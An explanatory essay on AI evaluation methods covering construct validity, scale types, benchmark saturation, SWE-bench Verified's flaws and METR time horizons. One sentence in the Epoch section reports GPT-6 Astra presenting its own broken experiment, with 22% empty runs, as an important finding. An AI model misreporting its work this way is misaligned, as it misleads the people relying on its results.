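# Measuring AI capability: proxy tasks and the scales used to compare models over time

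## From hard tasks to a number on an axis

AI evaluation means finding out what an AI system can do, usually by giving it tasks and scoring the results. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so that people can compare different models. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a new model, and forecasters and governments use those scores to judge how quickly AI is improving.

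Benchmarks often can't directly score the abilities people most want to know about. One example is the ability to do AI research, which matters because many forecasts of very fast progress assume that AI systems will soon take over the work of improving AI. A research project takes months and a lot of judgement, and experts can disagree about whether the result is any good. Evaluators therefore score something easier to measure, called the proxy, in place of the real-world ability, called the target. To follow progress over years, they also want to plot every model on one vertical scale, called a capability axis, against its release date.

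Getting from the target work to a number on an axis takes four steps, each of which loses some information: choosing part of the work, turning it into tasks with a scoring rule, combining the scores, and placing the models on a scale.

### Choosing a part and making it scorable

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reduces benchmark design to two decisions, what to measure and how to measure it. Most existing tests of AI research, as listed in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), measure how well an agent (a model with software that lets it run code and act over many steps) can improve a number that somebody else has chosen. RE-Bench has seven machine-learning engineering problems, and MLE-Bench has 75 data-science competitions from the website Kaggle. These tasks are real parts of a researcher's job, but they leave out choosing which hypotheses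 to test, deciding what evidence would settle the question, and noticing that an approach has failed and it is time to start over.

Each of the 36 tasks in *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) comes with an objective, a working but deliberately poor starting program, an expert's reference solution, a time limit and a program that checks the answer. Writing the tasks this way also settles in advance whether a better solution exists and what "better" means, which researchers often have to work out for themselves.

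In return, seven models could each make three attempts at every task, 756 runs in all, with an automatic verifier doing the checking. Such checks are objective, repeatable and cheap to scale up, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. (Cheap is relative. *EvalResearchBench* (2026) notes that repeated runs of complex benchmarks are costly enough that experts pick out subsets or design compact versions, which discards a bit more.)

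Kirgis and colleagues also tried the expensive alternative. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each, and had researchers who wrote the original papers grade the results as conference submissions. The grading took days of expert reading and yielded a sample of only two. The agents did nearly all the engineering unaided, including debugging rented processors and running hundreds of experiments. Both of the agents' papers still got clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6.

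Two papers, graded by people who knew that an AI had written them, are weak evidence about how far models are from doing research. They are better evidence that a high score on the parts of research that benchmarks measure can be a poor guide to performance on the parts they leave out.

### Does the task measure the ability?

Construct validity is psychologists' term for how well a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes a benchmark as a chain: a phenomenon, a task that represents it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim about the phenomenon. In GSM8K, a maths benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the reference answer.

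Any link can be weak. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American maths contest that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. An AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how well a model handles large numbers. With 29 expert reviewers, they examined 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The papers date from 2018 to 2024, so the review mostly misses recent agent benchmarks, some of which are much more realistic.

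Validity also depends on who takes the test. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, imagines giving a dog an intelligence test that works well on people. The dog scores zero, partly because it cannot read. Exams written for humans can be similarly misleading when a language model takes them. The model can fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, or pass without the other abilities that usually accompany a pass in humans.

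### Adding up the scores

Even if the tasks are good, each model's scores on the 36 tasks in *Beyond Final Scores* must be combined into one number to plot on a chart. The usual method is a plain average. Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *Position* that this assumes a theory of capability in which every question is equally informative. It also gives a lot of influence to whoever chose the tasks. Fifteen of the 36 concern system optimisation and four concern CUDA, the software for programming Nvidia's chips. In a plain average, the first group would carry 42% of the weight and the second 11%, and nothing about AI research requires those proportions.

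Tasks may also use different metrics, which evaluators have to convert before averaging. AIRS-Bench, the set of 20 machine-learning tasks used in the experiments in *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), takes the distance between a score and the best possible score, and uses −log₁₀ of that distance. Where the best possible score is 100%, a result of 90% becomes 1, 99% becomes 2 and 99.9% becomes 3. The step from 90% to 99% then counts as much as the step from 99% to 99.9%, although it is ten times bigger in raw points. The logarithm is a reasonable choice because each step removes nine-tenths of the remaining errors, but that choice affects which improvements count as large.

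An average also doesn't show which tasks a model can do. Two models that score 50% might have solved opposite halves of the test. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) argues that if one system wins on some tasks and loses on others, a single line from less to more capable might not exist. The fourth step is to place models on a single axis despite this problem. The axis can be the average itself, a fitted index that combines many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, or a time horizon, which is the task length, measured in human working time, at which a fitted curve predicts that a model will succeed half the time.

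### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The conclusions we can draw from a number depend on the kind of scale it belongs to. The psychologist S. S. Stevens devised the standard classification of scales, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains partly by using temperature as an example.

Sorting baths of water into cold, warm and hot puts them on an ordinal scale. The scale records only their order, so the labels 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 900 give the same information. Celsius is an interval scale because the step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as the step from 20 to 30. But its zero is arbitrary, so 60°C is not twice as hot as 30°C. Kelvin is a ratio scale because it starts from a true zero. The same two temperatures are 333 and 303 in kelvin, so the first is about 10% hotter than the second.

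Perrier applies the scheme to AI. A leaderboard position is ordinal, and training time is on a ratio scale. His example of an interval scale is a "hypothetical" capability score from a statistical model. Unfortunately, progress charts need an interval scale, because their slopes are meaningful only if equal distances up the axis represent equal amounts of progress.

Interval scales are harder to establish than a household thermometer suggests. *Inventing Temperature*, NYU's notes on Hasok Chang's history of thermometry, compares thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water, which agree at 0 and at 100. When the mercury reads 25, 50 and 75, the alcohol reads 22, 44 and 70, and the water reads 5, 26 and 57. All three rank the temperatures at these points in the same order. But as the mercury rises from 0 to 100 in four equal steps, the water thermometer rises by 5, 21, 31 and then 43,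 so on that instrument the warming appears to speed up. The physicist Ernst Mach held that there is no fact about which fluid expands most evenly until people agree on one as the standard.

### Four models on four axes

The same thing happens with models. Suppose a company releases one model a year, and the first four score 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% on the same test. The table shows those scores in three ways. The odds of success are the number of successes per failure, so a score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is zero at 50% and negative below it.

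| Model | Score | Doublings since the first model | Log-odds | Exponential: 2^(score/10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 0 | −1.39 | 4 |
| Second | 40% | 1.00 | −0.41 | 16 |
| Third | 60% | 1.58 | 0.41 | 64 |
| Fourth | 80% | 2.00 | 1.39 | 256 |
| Yearly gains | 20, 20, 20 | 1.00, 0.58, 0.42 | 0.98, 0.81, 0.98 | 12, 48, 192 |

Progress is steady when measured in raw scores. It is slowing when counted in doublings, because each model improves on its predecessor by a smaller factor. It is accelerating sharply on the exponential axis, where the fourth model accounts for three-quarters of all progress so far. An analyst using log-odds would have reported a slowdown after the third model and a recovery after the fourth.

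Each column rescales the others, keeping the ranking of the models but stretching or shrinking the gaps between them. If the test supports only the ranking, the data are equally consistent with "steady", "slowing" and "accelerating" progress. To choose one, an evaluator needs a further reason to think that equal steps on the chosen axis are equal steps in ability.

### The logistic curve

For log-odds, the usual reason comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that educational testers developed to estimate people's ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. In its common form, the chance p of a correct answer depends on the gap between the test-taker's ability θ and the question's difficulty b:

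p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

This is the logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S. If a = 1, the chance of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit higher, then to 88%, 95% and 98% with each further unit. So a one-unit gain in ability adds 23 percentage points in the middle of the curve and about three near the top. The number a, called the discrimination, sets how steeply the score rises with ability. Rearranging the formula shows that a(θ − b) is the log-odds of success. If all the questions in the toy test had the same difficulty and discrimination, the log-odds column would give the models' abilities, up to a choice of zero and unit.

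*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) summarises the dispute over whether this yields a true interval scale. Some researchers hold that statements about odds are meaningful as they stand, so one student's odds of answering a class of questions correctly really can be twice another's. Others reply that any order-preserving transformation of the fitted abilities gives an equally valid model.

Algebra supports the second group, at least about what the data can show. If we keep a = 1 and write w for e^θ and d for e^b, the formula becomes p = w / (w + d). This predicts the same chance of success as the original formula for every model on every question, so no set of test results could favour θ over w. Yet if the toy questions all have difficulty zero, the four models sit at 0.25, 0.67, 1.5 and 4 on the w scale, and progress is accelerating again. The first group can still rightly say that log-odds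 are a good quantity, but they describe success on these questions, and connecting that to the ability to do research takes a further argument.

### When a test runs out

Once a model scores 80% on a benchmark, later models can gain at most 20 points, so the line on a raw-score chart must eventually flatten, however fast models are improving. Log-odds have no such ceiling. If later models score 90%, 95% and 97.5%, the raw gains halve each time, while the gains in log-odds shrink only slightly (0.81, 0.75, 0.72). However, the last few percentage points depend on a few questions, and the answer key may be wrong for some of them.

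Saturation is the point at which models score so high that a test no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest score that seems attainable. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnated, and a better kind of model may separate the scores again. To measure how close the top scores are, they divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the statistical uncertainty in that gap to get R, then compute exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the models become impossible to tell apart. Of 60 language-model benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more.

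That count is less certain than it looks because it depends on how the uncertainty is calculated. To stop very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. For a test of 400 questions on which the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90%, their method gives a saturation index of 0.95 ("very high"), while the full question count gives 0.38 ("moderate"). When they switched to the full count across their whole set, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same band, but the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92). The data are therefore better evidence of which benchmarks are closer to saturation than of how many have reached it.

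When models saturate a valid test of a well-defined skill, they may have mastered that skill. The score alone cannot show this, because two systems that both score 99% may differ in ability if the test distinguishes poorly between high performers, as Burden notes.

### Which questions a score can answer

In February 2026 the researcher Lizka Vaintrob drew practical advice from these problems. She distinguishes mixed collections of tasks, which evaluators usually score by the fraction completed, from measures with natural units. FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard maths problems, is a mixed collection. If the leading score rises by 20 points, or 60 problems, a new training method may have sped up mathematical progress in general, or the latest model may have picked up one skill that 60 similar problems all happened to need. The chart would look the same in both cases, and only someone who examines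 the problems can tell which explanation is right.

Her examples of natural units include time horizons, the speed-up people get from working with AI, and the profit an agent earns. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) similarly contrasts hidden factors, whose scale is arbitrary, with magnitudes such as size or time, whose scale is clear.

By her account, a mixed collection of tasks can support a loose ranking of models and track milestones ("can any model do this yet?"), but it can't show that progress has slowed or jumped, that models are more than halfway to some goal, or that a trend line will reach anything meaningful by a given date. She doubts that pooling many benchmarks helps much, since their makers share habits and biases. Twenty benchmarks with the same trend might amount to three independent pieces of evidence. Often she would rather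 compare sample outputs from two models side by side.

Most of this follows from the difference between ordinal and interval scales. Natural units help less than their name suggests, because they fix only the scale of the proxy, not that of the underlying capability. An agent's profit in dollars has a true zero and equal steps, but it could still be a badly distorted measure of the agent's ability to do research. The advice against trend lines also seems too strict in one respect, because extending a benchmark's scores is a legitimate way to forecast those scores, even if nobody knows how they relate to capability.

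Some comparisons over time don't need an interval scale. If one company's model matches a rival's score eight months after the rival reached it, the lag on that test is eight months whichever axis in the table above is used. Months are a ratio scale, so it also makes sense to say that the lag has halved.

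## Software fixes: passing tests versus being accepted

Software projects keep descriptions of problems, the changes that fixed them, and tests to check the fixes. SWE-bench Verified turns these records into 500 programming problems, and its score became a standard part of announcements of new models. As a proxy for software engineering ability, it measures whether a model can change a program so that a hidden set of tests passes.

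### From a bug report to a score

Much open-source development happens in public, on sites such as GitHub. A user who finds a bug opens an issue, which is a written report. To fix the bug, someone writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the project's files, and submits it for review as a pull request. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reads it and either merges it into the official version or asks for changes.

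One issue came from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. It has a function that should find every number whose fifth power leaves the same remainder as 289 on division by 17. Since 289 is 17 × 17, that remainder is zero, so zero is a solution, but the function left it out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how an issue like this becomes a benchmark problem:

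1. Take the issue and the pull request that resolved it.
2. Roll the project's files back to the moment before the fix. The model gets this snapshot.
3. Use the text of the issue as the prompt.
4. Take the tests from the project and hide them from the model. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone. Others pass both before and after, to check that nothing else has broken.
5. Apply the model's patch and run all the tests. A single failure means that the problem counts as unsolved.

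Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, counts 2,294 problems in the original SWE-bench, of which 850 come from the web framework Django and 386 from SymPy. Two of the 12 projects therefore supply more than half the problems. Many problems were vague or had unfair tests, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three to a problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

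### What maintainers thought of the patches

Tests check only how a program behaves in the cases someone thought to include. A maintainer has to work with the code afterwards, so she also wants to know whether other people can read it, whether it follows the project's conventions, and whether it makes unnecessary changes.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured how much these extra checks matter. It paid four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, to review 296 AI-written patches to their own projects. The patches covered 95 of the 500 problems and came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest from September 2025. The maintainers reviewed them on GitHub much as they would any pull request, and METR didn't tell them who had written what. (They could sometimes have guessed, since AI code has recognisable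 habits.)

METR also mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged. This time the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches are accepted 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%.

Even with that adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' adjusted maintainer scores were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

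The adjustment is rough because it relies on only 47 human patches. A simple 95% interval for the 68% runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. But the uncertainty is too small to explain the gap. Based on METR's two figures, the average model scored about 58% on the tests and 23% with the maintainers before adjustment. Dividing the 23% by 55% instead of 68% gives an adjusted maintainer score of about 42%, which is still about 16 points below the test score.

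Some patches were rejected for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards. Other rejections were more serious because the patch broke other code or didn't properly fix the bug. The mix of reasons changed from one model to the next. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of patches that maintainers accepted hardly changed, but on many problems where the older model's patch had failed the tests, the newer model's patch failed only on code quality. This improvement showed up in the test results but would not have shown up in a count of merged patches. From Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the improvement was mostly in code quality, which the tests don't measure.

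METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code, because each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR also thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The review conditions were artificial too. Maintainers couldn't run their usual automatic checks, which may have made them more cautious, but METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI patches. The newest model in the study is now more than a year old, so "half" probably no longer describes current models.

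It is unclear whether the gap between test scores and maintainer scores is growing. Maintainer scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that led the field on release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend either way.

METR converted both sets of scores into time horizons, meaning the length of task that a model should manage half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on both, with 50 minutes according to the tests and 8 according to the maintainers. GPT-5 came second of the five models according to the tests, at 39 minutes, but tied for last according to the maintainers, at 2 minutes. These estimates are shaky because the problems cover a narrow range of lengths. Still, they show that changing the grader can change the order of the models, whereas changing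 the axis only stretches or shrinks the gaps between them.

METR had earlier made a smaller comparison of automatic scoring with holistic scoring, in which a person judges the whole piece of work. Its own staff reviewed one model's code on 18 tasks. The human solutions to those tasks changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. The two studies also used different reviewers and models, so comparing their results can't show whether the gap between automatic and holistic scores is larger for bigger changes.

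### Why OpenAI dropped the benchmark

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations.

OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 problems that its o3 model couldn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, including the SymPy problem. The original pull request fixed three separate issues, and the hidden tests cover all three, but the prompt describes only the missing zero. Models often fixed that bug but failed the tests for the other two. In another problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the prompt never mentions, so a working solution that uses any other name fails immediately.

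The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 found hard, but it still amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. An engineer who solved every fair problem and none of these 82 would score about 84%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had estimated that only 5–10% of the problems were flawed. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

METR's study assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. METR checked this on 27 issues and found only one where the tests had failed a good patch. OpenAI's audit suggests the assumption is less reliable for the hardest problems, though it doesn't affect METR's findings about patches that passed.

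OpenAI's other complaint was contamination, meaning that the models' training data had included the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting called `edit_only` that the prompt didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added that setting around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies, for up to 15 turns per problem, to test what they had memorized. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash produced the wording of one task and the exact fix when given only the problem's ID.

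Unfair tests lower scores, while memorised answers raise them. These effects could distort a chart of progress over time if their size differs between models. Newer models may have been trained on more material about the benchmark than older ones, and a model that has memorised a fix can pass even an unfair test, so part of the rise in scores could come from greater exposure to the benchmark. OpenAI says the scores increasingly reflect this exposure.

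OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but in a later audit it estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. The underlying problem is that people write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, not to judge other solutions.

### Scoring acceptance directly

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, tries to capture the maintainer's decision. Maintainers write tasks for their own projects and list what a solution must do. Some requirements are blockers, which means the maintainers would not merge code that failed them. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other solution gets a weighted score based on all the requirements it meets.

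Ordinary tests check some requirements. Other checks confirm that the patch changes only certain files, or that the tests the model wrote fail on the old code, as a useful test of a bug fix should. For readability and style, a language model compares the patch with the maintainer's written instructions. Another model can adapt the tests to the solution, so that a correct patch doesn't fail because of an unexpected function name.

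One task asks for a single new function to handle all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning, then printed the remaining lines directly to the same place. The user sees the right output, but if somebody later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new place. That fails a blocker, and no test of the program's present behaviour could have caught it.

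Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has 43% more blockers and draws on 55% more projects than version 1.1, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines. It also puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if the prompt mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in neighbouring code, the model should fix both.

Cognition's benchmark tests for requirements that its instructions don't state. OpenAI counted something similar as a fault in SWE-bench Verified, where tests covered things the prompt hadn't mentioned. Cognition argues that a good engineer could infer the unstated requirements from the instructions and the existing code. That distinction is reasonable, but somebody has to decide in each case what a good engineer would infer, and two maintainers might well disagree.

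| Model, in order of its score on version 1.1 | Version 1.1 | Points lost | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 9.1 | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 10.5 | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 26.1 | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 19.0 | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 21.2 | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 22.7 | 24.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 26.5 | 17.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 24.6 | 19.3% |

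In November 2026 Anthropic reported 49.1% on version 2.0 for its newer Claude Fable 5.2. These percentages aren't the shares of patches that a maintainer would merge, because a solution can clear every blocker and still lose points on style. At least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's attempts therefore cleared the blockers, and probably more. A person probably wouldn't score 100%, since METR's reviewers rejected almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted.

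The eight models' scores span 11 points on the old version and 28 on version 2.0. Cognition takes this as a sign that version 2.0 separates models more clearly. It may well do so, but a wider spread doesn't by itself mean a more precise test. Extra blockers could widen the spread just by giving more of the weaker models' solutions a score of zero.

Cognition also has a stake in the results because it trains the SWE-2 model, but SWE-2 falls from third place on the old version to sixth on the new one. The drop doesn't seem to come from tuning SWE-2 to the old test. Cognition built SWE-2 by further training Kimi K3 (*Introducing SWE-2*, 2026), and SWE-2 leads Kimi K3 by about six points on both versions.

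Cognition keeps the FrontierCode tasks private, which should reduce contamination but leaves outsiders with less to inspect. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page rates that version "Not enough info".

### Equal on an index, unequal at work

Epoch AI came closer to measuring the target by giving models its own employees' work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks, ranging from graphic design and short research reports to planning experiments. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

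Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each, meaning their work met 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, since the models may have met mainly the easier requirements. A worthless experiment can also meet many of the requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

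The average also leaves out the models' clearest success, a chart-making task that Epoch removed because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing the task makes sense if the aim is to find out what models can't yet do, but it also means that a finding of "no task fully automated" comes partly from how Epoch chose the tasks.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, though the two are roughly level at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks.

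The reverse was true in October, when the two companies' earlier models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, tied on Epoch's work but GPT-6 Astra led 169 to 166 on the index.

A tie on an index means that two models do about equally well on its mix of tasks, and the tie may not hold for a different mix. Suppose one model scores 90% on precisely specified tasks and 50% on open-ended ones, while another scores 70% on both. An index that weights the two kinds equally puts both models at 70%. In a job where four-fifths of the work is open-ended, the first would score 58% and the second would still score 70%.

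In Lee's breakdown for Epoch, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra scored two points above Fable 5.1 on the whole index but three points below it on the software benchmarks alone.

Saturation can also make two models look similarly capable. On version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, which tests models on command-line tasks, Cognition reports 92.8% for SWE-2 and 89.9% for GPT-6 Astra. On version 4, SWE-2 scores 27.3% and GPT-6 Astra scores 57.9%.

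The 17-point difference in Epoch's test also deserves some caution. When models attempt each of the 11 tasks only once, as in October, a single task can move a model's average by up to nine points. The test also represents work at just one small research organisation. The difference is good evidence that models tied on the index may not perform similarly at a job, but weaker evidence that Fable 5.2 is the better worker in general.

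### The price of human judgement

All of these closer proxies take a lot of skilled people's time. FrontierCode's maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. For the 150 tasks in the first version, that is over 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person, before anybody tested a model. Cognition can then reuse the maintainers' criteria for many models, because software applies them. At METR and Epoch, people grade the models' work, so every new model requires another round of reading.

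Human reviewers are also inconsistent. METR's reviewers rejected 32% of the human patches, yet they judged the average human patch to be about 90% of the way to being acceptable. Much of the disagreement was apparently over finishing touches, but a patch that lacks them counts as a complete failure when the decision is yes or no. METR also points out that maintainers' standards could change as AI writes more of their code. A fixed set of tests has its faults, but it applies the same standard to models from 2024 and 2026, which a panel of reviewers might not.

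Language models can grade more cheaply than people, and FrontierCode already uses them to assess style and readability. But in Epoch's November round, models preferred their own output to better human work, so an evaluator who relies on them has to keep checking their grades against people's.

A cheaper compromise is to run automatic tests on everything and have people review a sample, as METR did, to estimate how far the tests overstate acceptable work. That estimate goes out of date, because new models may improve in ways the tests don't measure, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. To use the estimate to correct a chart of progress, evaluators would have to repeat the human review for each new generation of models.

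## Human working time as the scale: METR's time horizon

A single benchmark saturates too quickly to follow AI progress for long. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein describes the time horizon as an attempt to plot many years of progress on one vertical axis. METR times people doing the same tasks it gives the models, and uses that time to measure each task's difficulty.

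### The tasks

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, built the first version from 170 tasks in three sets:

- SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) has 66 single-step tasks that take people between 1 and 30 seconds. One lists four file names, including `credentials.txt` and `main.py`, and asks which file is most likely to contain a password.
- HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) has 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take from one minute to 30 hours. A 56-minute example asks for a script that converts data from one format to another, using rules the solver has to infer from examples.
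- RE-Bench has seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. In one, the solver has to repair a language model whose internal representations of words are in the wrong order.

METR wrote SWAA because the shortest HCAST tasks take about a minute, which is too long for the oldest models. GPT-3 scored 65% on SWAA and zero on HCAST. The early part of METR's trend therefore depends entirely on tasks that people finish in under half a minute.

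### Timing people

For HCAST, METR paid people with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks in the same computer environment as the AI agents. It recorded their screens to prevent cheating and paid bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks in a web app that stopped timing when they chose an answer. On RE-Bench, people had eight hours to get the best score they could. METR treats every RE-Bench task as eight hours long, and an agent succeeds if it matches the average score of people who spent between seven and nine hours.

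If several people complete an HCAST task, its length is the geometric mean of their times. For two people who take one hour and four hours, this is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours, whereas an ordinary average would be two and a half. People's times on the same task tend to differ by multiples, so one very slow person could dominate an ordinary average. In January 2026 Thomas Kwa estimated, in a list of the method's limitations for METR (2026), that using ordinary averages would increase the calculated task lengths by about 25%.

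Only successful attempts count towards a task's length. Of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded. Rein says a failure might reveal little about the task, because METR may have picked somebody who had never used the necessary tool, or the person may have got bored, or given up early for a task with a better chance of a bonus.

Ignoring failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who would have needed longest never finish. This matters most for the longest tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeeded. When Kwa and colleagues calculated the baseliners' time horizon as if they were an AI agent, it came to about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider that figure artificially low because of the pay scheme. A model with a two-hour horizon could therefore be better or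 worse than people at two-hour tasks.

METR had no successful baseline for 21 HCAST tasks, so researchers estimated their lengths from similar tasks and from the runs METR's staff had done to check that the tasks worked.

The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, also worried that tasks can take the same time but require different levels of expertise. People who know how can multiply 67 by 34 on paper or solve a simple differential equation in a couple of minutes, but far fewer people know how to solve the equation. Rein replied that METR wants to leave expertise out because plenty of other benchmarks test for it. The time should then more closely reflect the number of actions a task requires. The time horizon is therefore designed to measure whether a model can keep a long piece of work on track more than how much it knows.

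### Whose time?

METR also had contractors attempt a few real issues from one of its software projects. The contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the project's maintainers. One bug took a maintainer 5 minutes to fix and a contractor 81. The models succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would predict. A two-hour task on METR's scale might therefore take somebody who knows the code between 7 and 24 minutes.

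If maintainers were faster than contractors by the same factor on every task, timing maintainers instead would lower all the horizons by that factor and leave the growth rate unchanged. A check on SWE-bench Verified suggests the factor varies. The benchmark's time estimates are for an engineer who has already spent a few hours getting to know the code. For tasks in the shortest band (under 15 minutes), METR took 3.9 minutes as the typical estimate, but contractors typically needed 33. For tasks in the one-to-four-hour band, the figures were 120 and 132 minutes. Getting to know the code probably adds a similar amount of time to any task, so it increases the time for short tasks by a much larger factor than for long ones.

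The choice of whose time to count can change how fast AI appears to improve, as well as how capable it appears to be. With the SWE-bench estimates, the time horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. That choice may not explain the whole gap, because the tasks also differ and METR timed people on only six SWE-bench problems.

### From pass rates to a horizon

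Each agent attempts each task about eight times, and METR marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. It then fits this curve:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function. METR fits h and β separately for each model. If t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

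This is the item response formula with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. Normally, a question's difficulty is estimated from which test-takers get it wrong, so one model's score can depend on which other models took the test. METR instead sets each task's difficulty in advance by how long it takes humans. To stop groups of similar tasks from dominating, it also gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

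Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate p, as Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, shows in a March 2026 analysis for METR (2026):

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has an h of about 12 hours and a β of about 0.6. For an 80% success rate, 1/p − 1 is 0.25, and 0.25 to the power of 1/0.6 is about 0.1. Its 80% horizon is therefore a tenth of 12 hours, or about 70 minutes. The same curve gives these predictions:

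| Human time | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 3 hours | 70% |
| 6 hours | 60% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

The formula also gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, but that number is unreliable. Kwa estimates that METR would need around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths to measure it. The tasks would also need to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them were broken, no model could reach 99% at any task length, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

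The 80% horizon is less reliable than the 50% horizon because both are calculated from the same two fitted numbers. If a model improves on very long tasks, the fitted curve may flatten, which can lower the model's 80% horizon.

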